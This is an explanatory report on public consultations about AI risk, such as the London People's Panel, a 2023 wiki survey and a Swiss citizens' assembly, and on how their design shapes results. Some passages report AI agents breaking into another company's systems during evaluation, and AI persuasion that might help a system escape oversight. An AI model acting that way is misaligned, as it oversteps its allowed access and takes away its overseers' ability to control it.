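# Public deliberation that sets present-day AI harms beside catastrophic risk

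## What these exercises are and why they put two kinds of AI risk together

Since 2023, governments, charities and AI companies have been asking ordinary people what to do about artificial intelligence. Some ask about its effects on daily life, such as unfair treatment of job applicants by hiring software. A few ask about its most extreme dangers, such as a system that nobody can stop. Others ask the same people about both, and the answers depend on how the organisers set up the exercise as well as on what participants think.

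An early example is the People's Panel on AI, which met in London for four days in the autumn of 2023. The nonprofit Connected by Data organised it in six weeks, and the Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for such groups, picked 12 people from across England. That same week, the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems. Panel members went to the AI Fringe, a separate set of events whose organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI.

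On the first day, members of the People's Panel on AI wondered whether AI could match the "sixth sense" with which people judge one another in a job interview, and they worried that unfair data would perpetuate inequality (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, 2023). Two days later they watched recordings of the closing session of the Summit at Bletchley. According to the UK government's summary (2023), one roundtable there had found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. By the time they watched the recordings, the members had discussed AI for about six hours, which the organisers judged enough for "informed views" (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023).

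On the last day, the panel listed what it had wanted to hear more about. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records that the list included both the current harms of AI, particularly through social media, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The list does not show which of the two the members would have put first.

### Timing and size

Present-day harms are damage that AI already does or is starting to do, such as biased decisions, job loss, misinformation and loss of privacy. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, from any cause. One danger can be both, because "present-day" describes timing and "catastrophic" describes size, though people often use the two terms as opposites.

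Misinformation is one example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, list an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda moved readers' agreement with a political claim by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda by human writers. Outside the laboratory, the present-day harm looks modest so far, since AI-generated material made up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. On a larger scale, the same ability to persuade could wear away public trust in information, and Bengio and colleagues add that it could help an AI system escape human oversight.

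Cyberattacks span an even wider range. Criminals already buy AI-generated ransomware on underground markets, and in November 2025 one AI developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort. The victim may be one company that loses a customer list, or critical infrastructure that millions of people depend on. So when a participant ranks "cyberattacks" near the top of a list, no one can tell from the ranking alone whether that person had an ordinary attack or a catastrophic one in mind.

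Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it similarly. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared published definitions and found no agreement on this point or on how capable a system would have to be. They proposed grading scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to halt. The lowest grade, "deviation", does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. On this scale, much of what counts as loss of control falls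 well short of catastrophe.

Loss of control is no longer purely a future risk. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues still wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at one company broke into the systems of another. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI, said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. People halted the incident, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. Still, people rating this risk now have a real case to consider, whereas in 2023 the risk was speculative. That alone makes results from the two periods hard to compare.

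### Four ways of asking the public

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. The People's Panel, with 12 members, was a very small one. A civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, was a more typical size, with 40 randomly selected residents who spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental footprint of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Mini-publics give people time to change their minds, but even 40 people are too few for percentages to mean much, and all of them have heard the same speakers.

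An opinion poll, by contrast, reaches many people, each of whom answers fixed questions alone, usually without having learned anything for the occasion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people online this way, but first showed some of them news headlines, which makes the study an experiment as well as a poll. Polls record something close to a first reaction, and researchers can measure how far that differs from a considered view. Stanford researchers had 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado deliberate on a Colorado law about decision-making algorithms, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether a panel's members formed their opinions through the deliberation or already held them.

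In a wiki survey, participants choose between pairs of statements and can add their own for others to judge. The best-known one on AI risk is in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). A thousand Americans chose between two endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Each statement gets a priority score from 0 to 100, based on how often voters prefer it to the statements it is paired with. Unlike a list of recommendations, this method forces participants to choose. But the scores are relative, so a statement can score low because people reject it or because they agree with it but prefer the alternatives.

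Focus groups are the least structured of the four. A moderator talks with perhaps six to ten people for an hour or two to hear which words they use and what worries them. The group does not have to agree on anything and seldom hears from experts. A remark from a focus group can explain a puzzling poll result, but it cannot establish how common a view is.

### Separate items or one shared problem

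A side-by-side design puts present-day harms and catastrophic risks to the same participants as separate items. A question of this type might read:

> Which of these should the government deal with first: biased hiring software, job losses, false news stories, or AI systems that people can no longer stop?

Shared-theme framing, also called a bridging framing, presents both kinds of risk as cases of one problem:

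> AI companies rarely answer for the damage they cause, whether a system unfairly rejects a job applicant or escapes its makers' control. What should the law require of them?

The first question makes people choose between the items, even if one measure would help with several of them. The second lets people agree on a measure without saying which danger they mainly want it for. Either question can be sensible, but it is a mistake to read an answer to the second as an answer to the first.

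Organisers sometimes choose the theme in advance. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' assemblies into international AI governance, works under the heading "Agency, Alignment & Accountability", which is broad enough to cover both an unfair benefits decision and a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. In other cases, someone sorts the contributions into themes at the end. California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. In October the governor's office listed the three themes with the strongest support in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One was holding AI companies accountable for harm they cause. One resident had suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box". Readers cannot tell from the theme which harms the other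 participants had in mind. Because anyone could join, the participants were probably people who already cared about AI, a bias that selecting people by lottery is meant to prevent.

### The quarrel of 2023 and the case for covering both

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which called the talk of extinction fearmongering. The editorial rested on what Hoes and Gilardi call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present-day harms. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must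 be before anyone may ignore it, and asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

The Summit at Bletchley Park came a few months later, and many people outside government thought its agenda took one side of this dispute. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) described criticism from civil society, industry and academia of the Summit's narrow focus on frontier AI. The organisers of the People's Panel shared this criticism, but they did not propose dropping the long-term dangers. Davies closed the week by asking whether the public could have a greater role in later summits, with safety taken seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term".

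Davies also gave a more practical reason, which is that public discussion of familiar technology can guide the rules for frontier systems. Panel members discussed who should control the recordings that smart speakers make and what social media algorithms should aim for. People know what they value in cases they have lived through. The argument is plausible for questions such as who should decide and who should know. It is less convincing where the two kinds of risk differ most, because a bad default on a smart speaker can be changed next year, whereas the severe forms of loss of control leave no chance to try again.

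Another argument concerns legitimacy. AI governance that leaves out the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash, according to the summary of the Citizens' Track report in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, likewise want decisions to include everyone, not just a privileged few. These are good reasons to consult the public, but they do not show that the same panel has to consider bias and extinction together. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, makes a democratic case for a global citizens' assembly on the single question of how fast the most powerful AI should advance. The Snohomish assembly considered only its own county's use of AI.

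The stronger argument for a joint exercise is about resources. Price points out that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk and that time and money are finite. If the public is to have a say in how they are divided, at least some participants must look at both kinds of risk together.

### Where the design enters the result

Someone has to list the risks before participants can discuss them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Organisers who took their list from the new edition would offer participants a different choice from organisers who used the old one. The Collective Intelligence Project's wiki survey let participants add their own statements, but staff still wrote 92 of the 136 and participants wrote 44.

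The evidence matters as much in a mini-public, where many members may be hearing about a risk for the first time. On the third day, the People's Panel could question a specialist from the Institute on the Future of Work in person. Members received the conclusions of the Summit's working groups as a recording, so they could not ask for clarification.

Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. A person who thinks human extinction is nearly impossible can give it the lowest rating for likelihood and the highest for impact without contradiction. A question about "concern" or "priority" leaves each participant to combine the two without showing how.

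Order effects are easy to handle in a survey, and Hoes and Gilardi shuffled the statements in their third study, but a live panel can go through its material in only one order. The People's Panel started with everyday applications of AI and discussed the Summit's conclusions later, when its members already had an idea of what AI was.

The theme of a discussion limits what it covers before anyone rates anything, and the members in London noticed this. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) reports that they asked at a public session, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They wanted to start from what is good for society rather than from the technology. That evening they tried out other opening questions, including how people want to work and travel. A conversation that starts with travel quickly gets to driverless cars, but might never get to a system that resists being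 switched off. Starting with who should be held accountable for harm would have allowed both topics, without anyone having to say which to deal with first.

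## Ranking every risk on one list: the 2023 exercise with 1,000 Americans

In the Collective Intelligence Project's wiki survey, which ran for two weeks in June 2023, participants chose between two risks in each vote. The list included copyright, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and machines taking over. A question about accountability would not have required the London panel to make such a choice.

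Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind, and Divya Siddarth, who had worked at Microsoft, founded the organisation that year. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to join a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the results. The organisers took no money from AI developers and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*.

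The practical aim was to decide which evaluations to build, meaning tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, reports that the ranked list would inform these tests and the criteria for releasing a model. Siddarth thought it useless to ask people directly which evaluations they would design, so the organisers asked what people wanted to ensure and planned to design the tests from the answers.

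### Who took part and who wrote the list

The 1,000 recruits matched the US census on age, gender, income and region. The published characteristics do not include education or political leaning. Recruiters told people that the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs and that the researchers in charge wanted to build AI in line with the public's values. This may have put off people who distrust the labs, but nobody measured whether it did. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The Collective Intelligence Project does not mention them when describing its sample, so it is unclear whether their votes count in the ranking.

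Before voting opened, staff wrote 92 seed statements under three headings: the nature of the risk, who uses or is affected by AI, and measurement and mitigation. The third heading covered who should check for risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results, so governance was on the list from the start without participants having to raise it. Each seed statement corresponded to one concern. For example, "The language model does not pretend to be human" stood for worries about systems that appear human.

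Participants then added their own statements, which staff moderated under rules set in advance. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant comments, and rewrote some sentences with confusing grammar. They also removed statements they could not act on, such as a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". After moderation, 44 statements from participants remained.

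The rule about action makes sense for a project looking for tests to build, since a call to stop AI doesn't suggest a test. But moderators kept a statement at the other extreme, which called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI run wild. So voters could reject unregulated AI but could not vote to stop AI altogether.

### How votes become scores

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes the method behind All Our Ideas, the website that hosted the vote. Voters can click "I can't decide" instead of choosing, and can stop after one pair or carry on for hundreds. The website chooses pairs at random but is more likely to choose those with few votes so far, which helps newly added statements catch up with the original ones.

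A statement's score estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen voter. For live results, the website uses a simple formula:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

For example, a hypothetical statement with 64 wins and 34 losses scores 100 × 65/100, or 65. A statement with no votes scores 50. One with three wins and no losses scores 80, where a plain winning percentage would give it 100. The formula reduces the effect of a lucky start but doesn't remove it, since 80 would still have topped the 2023 list by a wide margin.

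Salganik and Levy point out two weaknesses in the formula. It counts votes rather than voters, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of a person who votes once. It also gives a statement the same credit for beating a popular statement as for beating an unpopular one. They built a slower statistical model without these weaknesses, and in their two case studies its scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from the simple formula.

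The Collective Intelligence Project describes its priority score as a ratio of wins to losses, which fits the simple formula. If it used that formula, the votes may not mirror the country even if the sample does. Participants in Salganik and Levy's two open online surveys cast such uneven numbers of votes that keeping exactly ten per person would have meant discarding about three-quarters of all votes. Paid recruits may well have voted more evenly.

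Another complication affects even a perfect count. A score depends on which other statements are on the list, and adding statements can reverse the order of two that were already there. Suppose 100 invented people judge four statements:

- AI does not spread false news.
- AI cannot take over.
- An outside body checks AI before release.
- AI answers quickly.

Of these people, 45 put preventing a takeover first. Another 40 think takeover is science fiction and put it last, and the remaining 15 put it just above quick answers. So 45 people rank the takeover statement above the one on false news, 45 rank it above outside checks, and 60 rank it above quick answers, an average of 50. Fifty-five people rank the false news statement above takeover and 95 rank it above quick answers, but only 30 rank it above outside checks, an average of 60.

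Now the organisers add three more statements about outside checks, each exactly as popular as the original:

| Invented statement | Score on the list of four | Score on the list of seven |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not spread false news | 60 | 45 |
| AI cannot take over | 50 | 47.5 |

The statement on takeover now ranks ahead of the one on false news, although nobody has changed their mind, because the false news statement does badly when paired with outside checks and is now paired with them more often.

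The real list was similarly lopsided, with 32 statements on governance and three on AI's effects on people's thinking. If the website spread the pairs evenly, any statement on a specific harm was paired with a governance statement almost a quarter of the time. We would need the individual votes to tell which harms gained or lost from this.

### The top and bottom of the list

The highest and lowest of the 136 statements, with some of the wording shortened, were these:

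| Place | Statement | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand what the models are and how they work; overreliance on something they don't understand "is a huge concern" | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls exist for checking facts and detecting hate speech and violence, and harmful questions get no answer | 64 |
| 4 | "It is used to help (not hurt) people" | 64 |
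| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and people with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| 132 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| 135 | AI models should be free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
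| 136 | Get rid of regulations and "just let it run wild" | 20 |

Participants wrote less than a third of the list but all of the top five risks. The chance of that would be about 0.3% if authorship had nothing to do with ranking. Participants also wrote most of the highest-scoring ideas in Salganik and Levy's case studies, with eight of the top ten in a New York City survey and seven of the top ten in an OECD survey. That was partly because participants' ideas far outnumbered the organisers' in those surveys, which was not the case in 2023.

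A more likely explanation for the 2023 ranking is the breadth of the statements. Staff wrote each seed statement about a single concern, but the third-place statement covers at least four, and the fourth-place statement is almost impossible to oppose. The winning statement combines a remedy (understanding) with a risk (overreliance), so we can't tell from its score of 67 which of them attracted the votes.

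Wording also mattered among narrower statements. One about AI that people use to "spread misinformation" came 8th, while one about AI "used for disinformation" came 35th. Few voters can have had a firm view on the difference. The gap in rank probably has a lot to do with how close the scores are, since all but three of the 136 fall between 37 and 67. With 200 votes on a statement, chance alone would give its score a margin of error of about seven points either way. The Collective Intelligence Project printed single numbers without such margins, unlike Salganik and Levy, who printed them beside their results.

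Some low scores are hard to interpret. The statement about a model that "does just repeat" what users will agree with is presumably missing a "not". Voters had good reason to reject it as printed, since it would have the model flatter users.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar problem. Added to the words "I want to make sure", it reads as a wish that AI models be dangerous. Even a voter who ignored the grammar had to accept both a claim about danger and a very strict remedy, which for nuclear weapons means a ban on private ownership. So the 35 is weak evidence that Americans thought little of extreme risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters from July 2023, a month after the wiki survey, in which 70% agreed with the statement on extinction that AI scientists and company heads had signed that May. Agreeing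 was easy, because respondents did not have to choose the statement over anything else.

### Fifteen categories

Staff also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. They marked whether each category was about a type of risk or how to deal with risks. The category counts add up to 166, so some statements belong to more than one category.

| Place | Category | Statements | About |
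|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | How to deal with risks |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | How to deal with risks |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | How to deal with risks |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Type of risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Type of risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Type of risk |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the structure of the AI industry) | 6 | Type of risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Type of risk |
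| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Type of risk |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Type of risk |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Type of risk |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Type of risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Type of risk |
| 14 | Accessibility and who feels the impact | 9 | Type of risk |
| 15 | Non-interference (against heavy-handed rules) | 3 | How to deal with risks |

In June 2023, a broad sample of Americans ranked "advanced AI", which covers systems that take over or develop survival instincts, third among 11 types of risk. It ranked above present-day harms such as diversity and inclusion, which covers unequal treatment, and social and economic effects, which include jobs.

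The ranking does not show that participants cared more about takeover than about bias. It leaves out how far apart the categories were, and because individual scores were so close together, the averages of neighbouring categories may hardly differ. A statement can also score low because a minority dislikes it. Democracy Technologies reports that in a separate exercise run by the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic, 56% of participants wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% were against. If statements about diversity split voters in the same way, their average would fall even though most people supported them.

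Misuse ranked highest among the types of risk, but the category includes scams and misinformation as well as biological weapons. It is therefore unclear whether people ranked it highest because of present-day harms or catastrophic ones, and a high rank for "cyberattacks" would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Do people care more about governance than about any risk?

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. Citizens Foundation, the Icelandic nonprofit behind the voting platform, repeated this in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The conclusion has some support, because governance was by far the largest category, with 32 statements, and a few popular statements raise an average over 32 less than an average over five. The organisers thought governance's third place was significant for that reason.

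But governance is supposed to remedy the risks, so preferring it to avoiding them would be odd, like wanting fire inspections more than wanting "no kitchen fires". A vote between a remedy and the risk it addresses can show which statement covers more of what the voter wants. Broad remedies do well in such votes even when they are nobody's first choice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a third of voters fear biased decisions most, a third fear false news and a third fear takeover. All of them put oversight second and are indifferent between the other two risks. Oversight then beats each risk with two-thirds of the voters and scores 67, while each risk scores about 44. Oversight wins easily even though no voter put it first. The real scores may have come about differently, but votes like these would produce much the same scores, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether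 such agreement hides deeper disagreement.

The last-placed category, non-interference, also fits poorly with the organisers' conclusion, because it is about how to deal with risks, just like the top three categories. Voters liked statements in favour of control and disliked statements against it, so they evidently did not prefer statements about governance in general to statements about harm. Their votes support a simpler finding, that most participants wanted AI regulated.

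The coders also partly decided what counted as a remedy or a risk. The oversight category includes statements about how far people can control AI systems and how independent the systems are of human input. These are close to statements about loss of control, but worded as goals. If the coders had filed them under "Advanced AI", the category for extreme risks might have ranked higher and governance's lead might have shrunk.

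Averages also hide variation within categories. The winning statement mentions overreliance, and staff named tests for overreliance as the way to assess cognitive impact, yet cognitive impact ranked 12th of 15. Someone reading only the category table would think participants hardly worried about what AI does to people's minds, even though the list of top statements makes it look like their main concern.

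Researchers disagree about whether forcing a choice makes sense. Salganik and Levy see it as a strength for policy, because money is limited and voters cannot call everything important. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) argues that paired choices may not be useful where options can carry equal weight and choosing one does not mean giving up another. The Collective Intelligence Project focused on evaluations because they are cumulative, so a developer can build one test for manipulation and another for bias. That reasoning weakens the case for paired choices here. A laboratory still has to decide which test to build first, but voters were never told they were making that choice.

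### Six participants and OpenAI's reply

The voters heard no evidence and did not discuss anything with one another. Six of them had the chance to talk at the roundtable with OpenAI. Staff contacted the first few people who had said they were interested, spoke with each for 15 to 30 minutes and picked six. Because these six were keen volunteers, they cannot represent the 1,000.

Participants' comments made the winning statement easier to understand. One woman compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which she said had left people unable to find their own way. She feared that people would stop thinking critically and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant worried that AI would eventually make every decision better than people, that governments would rely on it, and that people would "lose control over our life". A ranking counts both concerns as votes about overreliance,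 although the first is a present-day harm and the second is close to a gradual loss of control, in which no system has to seize power by force.

The organisers then recommended that companies monitor the effects of AI after release, build tests for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their systems, invest in public understanding and create forums for public input. None of these six recommendations dealt specifically with takeover, although staff had listed tests for power-seeking behaviour as a possible response to the "Advanced AI" statements.

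The Collective Intelligence Project's report included OpenAI's response. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, and pointed to its existing work. It also described a network of outside testers and ten teams it was funding to experiment with democratic input. It committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations but, as Democracy Technologies noted, outlined no specific steps. It did not address the second-ranked statement, which asked for sufficient regulation.

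### Later uses of the method

These results date from about seven months after the launch of ChatGPT and three years before AI agents broke into another company's systems. Opinion may have been changing even that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next. A new vote on the same 136 statements would show whether opinion has changed since, but no one seems to have held one.

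The closest repeat of the method had a narrower subject. In August 2024, the NJ AI Task Force, which advised New Jersey's governor, asked more than 2,200 private-sector workers how generative AI would most affect the state's workforce over five years. According to Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025), a language model had drafted the 96 statements, and about 60% of them were negative. Almost all of the top 50 were negative. A random draw of 50 would have included about 30 negative statements, so the list's composition cannot explain the workers' pessimism.

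The workers' highest-ranked worry was that privacy law would fail to keep pace with AI surveillance, followed by insecurity at work. The task force's four workforce recommendations covered skills, career advice, support for changing jobs and help for small businesses, but not surveillance. The exercise's question was only about work, so the results could not reveal anything about catastrophic risk. The workers were also not a representative sample.

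Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, came closer to the breadth of the 2023 list. They took 20 fears and 20 hopes from interviews with prominent people in AI and showed ten random pairs to each of 330 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants imagined themselves ten years ahead and answered the question "What do you wish we spent the money on?", which makes the scarcity explicit, as the 2023 sentence did not. They had already written down their own fears and hopes and seen those of the prominent people, but they could not add items to the pairs. Each item came up at most about 165 times, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Moreira and colleagues concluded from the whole exercise, including what participants wrote in their own words, that the public fears AI getting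 out of control.

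## Panels that heard evidence on both: what they were told and what they recommended

Voters in the 2023 wiki survey had to choose between risks without hearing any evidence. Members of a mini-public usually hear plenty of evidence but can write their recommendations without choosing between risks. Few panels have heard about both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, and those that did heard far more about present-day harms.

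### Four days in London

The People's Panel on AI probably came closest to an even hearing, because its members followed both the Safety Summit and the Fringe. The Sortition Foundation recruited them by writing to people on an opt-in list, and more than 490 expressed an interest (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). From these volunteers it drew six men and six women aged 22 to 70. Some felt confident explaining how AI works, and others were completely new to it. Eleven of the 12 completed the week.

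Six days before they came to London, the members met on Zoom for two hours, and staff asked which AI issues were already on their minds. They mentioned healthcare, social media, manipulated information, jobs and growing reliance on AI. On safety, they asked whether AI could get into the wrong hands. Davies's list of their answers does not include a system that people could not stop.

The first day in London included a session on AI safety with Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, and the MP Chloe Smith. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy describes a session with the same two speakers, in which Shadbolt said that frontier models were not conscious and would not become so. This has little to do with loss of control, since a system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, though it may have reassured some listeners. Members also heard from Nick Clegg of Meta and the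 *Financial Times* journalist Madhumita Murgia, and ended the day with an hour's discussion supported by Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation.

On the second day they tried out generative AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists. Many were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about recent events and still named Boris Johnson as prime minister. "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful," one facilitator concluded, according to Davies. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the tools of 2023, but trying the AI agents of 2026 might have had a different effect.

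On the third day, members watched recordings from the Summit. Connected by Data lists four other items for that day: Fringe sessions on the future of work, a discussion with four experts about who should do what in governing AI, a Fringe panel on protecting democratic institutions, and an exercise in which members wrote a "postcard" from 2028. The postcards described a world where AI was going well, with better cancer research, cheaper transport, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. None mentioned an averted disaster, but members had been asked for good outcomes, and few people would respond by listing things that had not happened.

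### Seven recommendations and what they left out

Members had the Friday morning to agree on their recommendations, and presented them at 1.30 that afternoon. As Davies lists them, they were:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south.
2. A system of governance in the UK with citizens at its centre, to which roundtables of experts supply evidence.
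3. Awareness-raising in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, about risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to pay for.
5. A continued national conversation, in which the People's Panel would keep its place.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
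7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models whose contents developers would share when something went wrong.

Only the third and fourth are about particular harms. The others deal mostly with who should decide and what they should disclose.

The same morning, members reviewed the Fringe and the Summit and listed what they had wanted to hear more about. The list covered current harms, AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, AI and the climate, the power that technologists hold and who should have it, and how to involve citizens. The catastrophic item, a weapon, fits the members' early question about the wrong hands better than it fits loss of control.

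This list shows where members got less than they wanted, so it should not be read as the panel's top five concerns. Jobs are not on it, but members listed them among the subjects they had been glad to hear about, and the Fringe had spent a good deal of time on jobs.

More of what members discussed appears in AI Fringe's collection of perspectives from the event, which came out some months later and has a chapter on the panel. They had drawn "red lines" that AI should not cross, including profiling that creates an atmosphere of discrimination. They had also called for binding law with consequences for those who break it, and one member asked how anyone could regulate without repercussions. Following each subject through to the final text gives this picture:

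| Subject | Where members raised it | In the seven recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Zoom call and later discussions | Yes, in the fourth |
| Social media | Zoom call, red lines, "wanted to hear more" | As an example, in the third |
| Power of technologists | "Wanted to hear more" | Indirectly, in the second |
| Climate | Second day, "wanted to hear more" | No |
| Discriminatory profiling | Red lines | No |
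| Penalties for breaking the law | Discussion of regulation | No |
| AI as a weapon of mass destruction | "Wanted to hear more" | No |

The row on penalties is the most useful for interpreting the others, because members evidently felt strongly about penalties, yet no recommendation mentions them. The absence of weapons from the recommendations therefore cannot show that members cared little about weapons.

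They may have expected a global body to handle it, but the recommendation doesn't specify which dangers the body should address. The flight recorder is better suited to ordinary failures and contained incidents, because someone has to survive to read it.

There is some evidence that members leaned towards present-day harms. In a summary of the facilitators' findings, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) lists a focus on the problems people face today, including the struggles of younger generations, as one of the panel's values. But it is one of several, and AI Fringe's chapter notes that members did not agree on everything. Davies's bulletins do not report votes or any recommendations that members considered and dropped.

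The AI Fringe chapter, which Connected by Data edited, omits weapons of mass destruction altogether. It groups the panel's concerns under trust, education, social media, work and regulation, and leaves out the list of what members had wanted to hear more about. It also proposes judging government policy by whether AI delivers public good, rather than by whether the government prevented the worst harms. This follows from the members' wish to start with what is good for society, but a member who wanted safeguards against weapons of mass destruction might reasonably have asked for both tests. The industry chapter in the same publication argues that existential risks fall outside the general public's "sphere of influence", although the panel's first recommendation had been a global body with citizens on it.

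### Switzerland: in the questionnaire but not on the programme

Two years later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Its AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, an association that runs such processes, designed it. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire, of whom 177 were willing and free to attend. The organisers then held a weighted lottery to balance age, sex, education and political leaning.

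All 40 members had therefore filled in the questionnaire, which put both kinds of risk side by side. These are the shares of all 734 respondents who said they were very or extremely concerned:

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses such as hacking | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
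| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* also reports that 40% of respondents picked preventing uncontrolled AI when they could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Many of the people in the pool from which the organisers drew the assembly therefore already took this risk seriously.

The programme, as the Center describes it, did not cover loss of control. On the first day Marcel Salathé, co-director of the Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and what Switzerland is doing. Two members of parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. On the second day Salathé and Olga Baranova, of the organisation CH++, spoke about the transition AI is bringing. Members may have asked about loss of control in the question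 sessions, but the Center does not report their questions.

By the end of the second day, after workshops and a preference vote, members had narrowed their concerns to eight clusters of issues. On the third day, working groups argued over which five mattered most. They merged some clusters and made one a separate theme, though other groups could still take up parts of it. On the last day, members drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they had to choose.

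The Center gives no figures for any of these votes. We know on which day members set an issue aside, but the Center does not name it. Neither uncontrolled AI nor the environment has its own issue in the final text, so it could have been either of those, or something else.

The five surviving issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of what AI produces, and responsible practices. Under these headings the assembly made 20 proposals, including:

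- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label for works made by people
- a task force against cybercrime
- more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, so that people keep meeting in person

The participants come closest to addressing loss of control in the preamble, where they call for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". None of the 20 proposals sets such a limit. Timing may explain this. The Center writes that the preamble came from spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly, and members had settled on their five issues long before then.

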